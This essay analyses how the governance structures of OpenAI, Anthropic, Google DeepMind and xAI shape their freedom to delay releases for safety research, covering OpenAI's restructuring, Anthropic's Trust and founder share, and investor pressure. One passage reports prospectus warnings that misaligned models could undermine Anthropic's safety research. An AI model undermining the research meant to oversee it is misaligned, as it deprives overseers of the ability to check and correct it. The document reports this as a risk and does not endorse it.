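OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, with a cap on what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled both and was supposed to put the mission before returns, so in principle it could let the company wait as long as it liked. In November 2023 the board removed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave way, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Harvard Law*. Many employees had been about to sell shares in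 a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Staff and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, turned out to have more influence than the board that legally controlled the company.

Investors then set deadlines for changing the structure. When OpenAI raised money in October 2024, it had two years to become a for-profit company or the investment would turn into debt, *The New York Times* reported. Under SoftBank's terms of March 2025, a round of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by 31 December 2025. OpenAI finished restructuring on 28 October, nine weeks before that deadline.

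The change affects slow work indirectly. With the cap gone, investors have more to gain from fast growth, though neither deadline required OpenAI to release a model or cut a safety project. The SoftBank deadline may have helped the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion by waiting, so it had good reason to accept their conditions. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, it had already dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control.

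In February 2026 *The Information* reported that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI might depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. If that condition still applies, postponing the listing for safety reasons could also delay the $35 billion, which is more than OpenAI was trying to raise from other investors that December.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require more safeguards or stop a model's release, even when OpenAI's safety framework would allow it.

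The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on several terms:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- The safety committee stays part of the Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can observe the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, have to be people who don't also sit on the company's board.
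- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The rule about safety questions goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law. If directors follow it, they can't use a funding round or a bad quarter to justify an unsafe release. The rule does much less for research that takes years. A committee with a veto can stop a launch next week, but none of these terms gives a research team chips or staff, and directors could easily treat the division of computing power as a business question.

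Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, of Harvard Law School, doubt that the new structure constrains anyone. Fried told Gioino that Altman selected the current board, and that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the board of the company it oversees. If the Foundation's directors overruled the company's board, they would therefore mostly be overruling themselves. If the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, Fried wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement.

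### What public benefit law allows

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must consider shareholders' returns, the company's stated purpose and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Courts will generally accept a decision if the directors informed themselves and had no conflict of interest, and if a sensible person could approve it. A board could probably spend $200 million a year on fully explaining neural networks, or nothing, without breaking the law.

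Directors of an ordinary company also have wide freedom to invest for the long run if they can argue that shareholders will eventually benefit. Public benefit status matters most for spending that would never benefit shareholders, such as protecting a model from a spy whose theft would not affect the lab's sales. It is therefore a better remedy for externalities than for short-termism.

Only shareholders can sue to make directors respect the balance. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, 2% was worth about $17 billion, but $2 million worth will be enough once the company lists. Going public therefore makes the purpose easier to enforce, although shareholders who sued for more spending on the safety of people outside the company would usually be acting against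 their own financial interest. Those people cannot sue under this law, though they may have other claims if the company injures them.

OpenAI has an additional check because the attorneys general can sue its charitable parent without owning shares. Private critics have had less success. Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over its shift towards profit, and a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026.

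### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company set up the Trust as a body of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, whose power over the board would grow over time. By the time of the listing, the Trust's power worked in three steps.

1. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.
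2. The Trust owns the company's only Class T share, which pays no dividends. With it, the trustees elect and can remove four of the seven directors, though one of those seats needs an extra approval.
3. The four directors can outvote the other three on the board, which has the power to replace the chief executive.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the Trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026. One of the Trust's directors resigned in May, however, and the trustees still hadn't filled the seat in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors from the Trust and three others, so the Trust had no majority for several months, and under the charter of the time Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie.

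The trustees have little reason to hurry the company. When Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined them, it stressed that trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. The other trustees at the listing led a global health organisation, ran a national security think tank and taught physics at Harvard. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters for slow research, because trustees who can't judge whether a three-year programme is worth continuing must rely on the managers who might want to cut it.

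Also in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its most demanding safety promise, which was to pause even if other labs did not. The trustees' right to choose most of the board did not prevent this. They may have agreed with the company's reasons, but nothing public shows what they thought of the change.

### The founders' share

When Anthropic listed, it added a second centre of power, a company owned by its seven founders. The company holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. Issuing more stock can't dilute that vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the arrangement was meant to help insulate the founders from shareholder pressure, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

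The founders decide how to use the share by majority vote among themselves, and it lets them elect the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, hold two of those seats. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Outside shareholders could therefore decide a vote only if the founders were split.

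The founders' control no longer depends on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each has about 240 million shares. At the offer price, the seven together owned roughly 9% of Anthropic. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still control half the votes.

### How the structure could change

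The Trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days. A founder can lose their place there by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If the founders' share lapsed, the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms. Shareholders could then replace only some of the directors each year, so outside investors couldn't quickly take over. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* compares this arrangement to the US Senate.

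It is less clear how anyone could overrule the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who worked on the Trust's design, explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. It described this power as a failsafe to protect shareholders. Critics thought it could defeat the Trust's purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic hadn't shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

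Fried sees the same provision as the structure's main strength, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far". Fried and Reiter cite the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a warning. Its parent company, Unilever, had accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months. In 2022 it overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

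That example was a public fight over a single decision. A board would usually protect slow research by asking about budgets every few months, and owners are less likely to remove anyone over that.

The power to overrule the Trust may since have passed from investors to insiders. The charter of September 2026 contained nothing that let shareholders override the Trust, according to loops, who concluded that any such provision must be in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. In the listing, employees received a special class of shares that lets them vote on only a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right, impatient investors can't abolish the Trust, but it can still be abolished by founders and employees whose wealth is largely in Anthropic shares.

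### What public shareholders can do

Anthropic tells buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. These shareholders can't elect a director against the founders' wishes, and the Trust's seats aren't open to them. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but they have almost no votes, so Google, a direct competitor, can't use its shares to slow Anthropic down or speed it up.

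Shareholders have less protection from stock exchange rules than usual. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some requirements, such as having only independent directors on its nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Anthropic has a separate board committee for safety and risk. One of the committee's two members runs the drug maker Novartis, so has experience of research that takes many years.

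Shareholders can always sell their shares. They can also sue if they think the company misled them, which is one reason a prospectus contains so many warnings.

### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic warns with unusual directness that decisions made under its structure "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of its shares, according to an early copy of the filing described in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. By including long-term interests, Anthropic warns that it may never recover the money it gives up, unlike a company that sacrifices this year's profit for a larger one later.

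The filing also gives the example of Anthropic choosing not to build models that generate images and video, which could have sold well, so that it could use the computing power for its research and safety priorities. The example is weaker than it looks because "research" includes making models more capable, and because concentrating on business customers brought in revenue very quickly.

In a letter published with the prospectus, the founders promise to keep advertising out of Claude, because advertising revenue targets would push the company to maximise the time people spend with Claude. They also keep the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if this puts the company at a competitive disadvantage (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*), but they don't commit to doing so. The delay to pretraining is the only such slowdown whose length the prospectus gives.

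Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. In his reading, the core of its business plan is AI that helps build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. If that is the plan, the founders have a strong commercial reason to hurry, and their voting control does not remove it.

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 cover risks, including threats to its safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warnings that its models do a growing share of that research, that misaligned models could undermine it, and that the company's ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline". These warnings are easy to make and protect Anthropic in court, so they are weak evidence that it will act on them.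 But they do make it harder for a shareholder to complain later that safety work came as a surprise.

### Alphabet and xAI

Alphabet has no trust and no stated public purpose for its directors to weigh. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control the company through shares with ten votes each. In 2025 they had slightly more than half of all votes. They could let Google DeepMind spend ten years on a safety project, and no group of outside shareholders could outvote them.

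Google's founders could also make the company hurry. In February 2025 Brin told staff working on Gemini that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended a 60-hour week, according to *The New York Times*, though nobody could have dismissed him over a weak quarter. DeepMind had earlier asked for a legal structure more like a nonprofit's, to gain some protection from its owner. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. Founder control of the parent company therefore did not give DeepMind itself the right to wait.

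Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose. xAI had given up that status by May 2024, according to records that CNBC reported on more than a year later. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public four months later. A public purpose that the controlling owner can drop does very little to protect slow safety research from that owner.

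| Lab | Who chooses the board | Who can make it hurry | Who can let it wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | New investors, and staff who own shares | The Foundation, whose safety committee can also stop a release |
| Anthropic | The Trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | The founders, within limits set by the board | The founders, if the Trust's directors agree |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with its founders holding most votes | Page, Brin and Alphabet's managers | The same people |
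| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, with Musk in control | Musk | Musk |

In the spring and summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model with a late or missing safety report. Anthropic, the only public benefit corporation among the four at the time, published its report for Claude 4 on time. But OpenAI was then controlled by a nonprofit, which had a stronger formal duty to its mission than Anthropic's directors had to theirs. Four companies are also too few to separate the effect of legal form from the effect of the people running them.

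### Pressure that votes don't stop

Founder control removes the threat of a takeover, but not the other reasons Stein gives for managers to care about today's share price: share sales, pay and the need to issue more stock.

Founders who intend to keep their shares have less reason to boost current earnings at the expense of later ones. With the numbers used earlier for Stein's formula, a manager who sells 5% of their shares, rather than 20%, gives up at most $1.33 of next year's earnings to show one more dollar now. That is fairly close to the $1.10 that is best for the company. But if charities soon sell the shares donated under the founders' pledge, and the founders care how much the sales raise, the founders may watch the price as closely as if they were selling the shares themselves.

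The founders' shares give them a much larger interest in the share price than their pay does. Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, while a 10% fall from the offer price would reduce the value of his shares by about $2 billion. The share price probably matters more for everyone else. If it drops, employees' shares and options lose value, and rivals can hire those employees more cheaply. Researchers who could leave within weeks have some power to press a company to move faster, even without a vote, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023.

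Anthropic had little need for new money in late 2026. Zinner puts the net proceeds of its listing and a private share sale at about $117 billion. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, so the proceeds would cover about 20 months of commitments at that rate, without counting revenue. The pressure to raise money could return, because most of the commitments fall due after that year.

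Suppliers can also influence Anthropic through contracts instead of votes. Google had promised another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and AMD up to $2.5 billion as Anthropic puts AMD's chips into use. If Anthropic slowed its growth and installed those chips later, the AMD money could come later too. Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

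The structure gives a lab no control over customers or rivals, and businesses can leave if they find a better model elsewhere. Competition is probably the largest reason for frequent releases, so even complete protection from shareholders would leave much of the pressure to move quickly. The structure could help if it let a lab lose some customers for a year without anyone losing their job. The lab would have to give up market share deliberately, which Amodei has so far been willing to do only for weeks.

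### A shield for the mission or for the founders

Supporters of founder control think impatient shareholders are the main danger to the mission. In its filing, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Bernstein's study gives this view some support, since the quality of inventions fell less after a company went public if its chief executive was hard to remove.

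Founder control doesn't seem to hurt shareholders. Technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. This may only be because investors want shares in the most promising companies badly enough to let founders keep more control.

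Critics reply that shareholders sometimes ask for caution. Meta resisted activist shareholders for years when they raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and Mark Zuckerberg's votes let it ignore them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Better scrutiny by owners might have made the company safer and richer.

The information problem may also get worse when nobody outside the company can challenge the founders. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, writes that former employees described a company where staff felt unable to question the official line. The account is anonymous and appears in an opinion column, but it concerns employees, who are best placed to notice when a slow project has lost its staff. Vonk thinks that because shareholder oversight was deliberately disabled, only governments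 can oversee the company. This overlooks the Trust, though the Trust would also depend on hearing from employees.

Both sides agree that control gives the founders' beliefs more influence. Founders who think a five-year security project is essential can protect it through several bad quarters, as long as the Trust's directors agree. They can also cancel it without asking investors if they expect powerful AI within two years, and call the decision part of the mission. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks in May 2026 followed this second line of reasoning, and the founders' new votes would not have changed the result.

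The Trust could correct such a mistake because its members don't need the founders' approval to keep their seats. They would have to know which long projects the company had postponed and be willing to replace directors over the delays. Anthropic already publishes target dates for some of its safety work, so the trustees could start by asking about every date that has changed.
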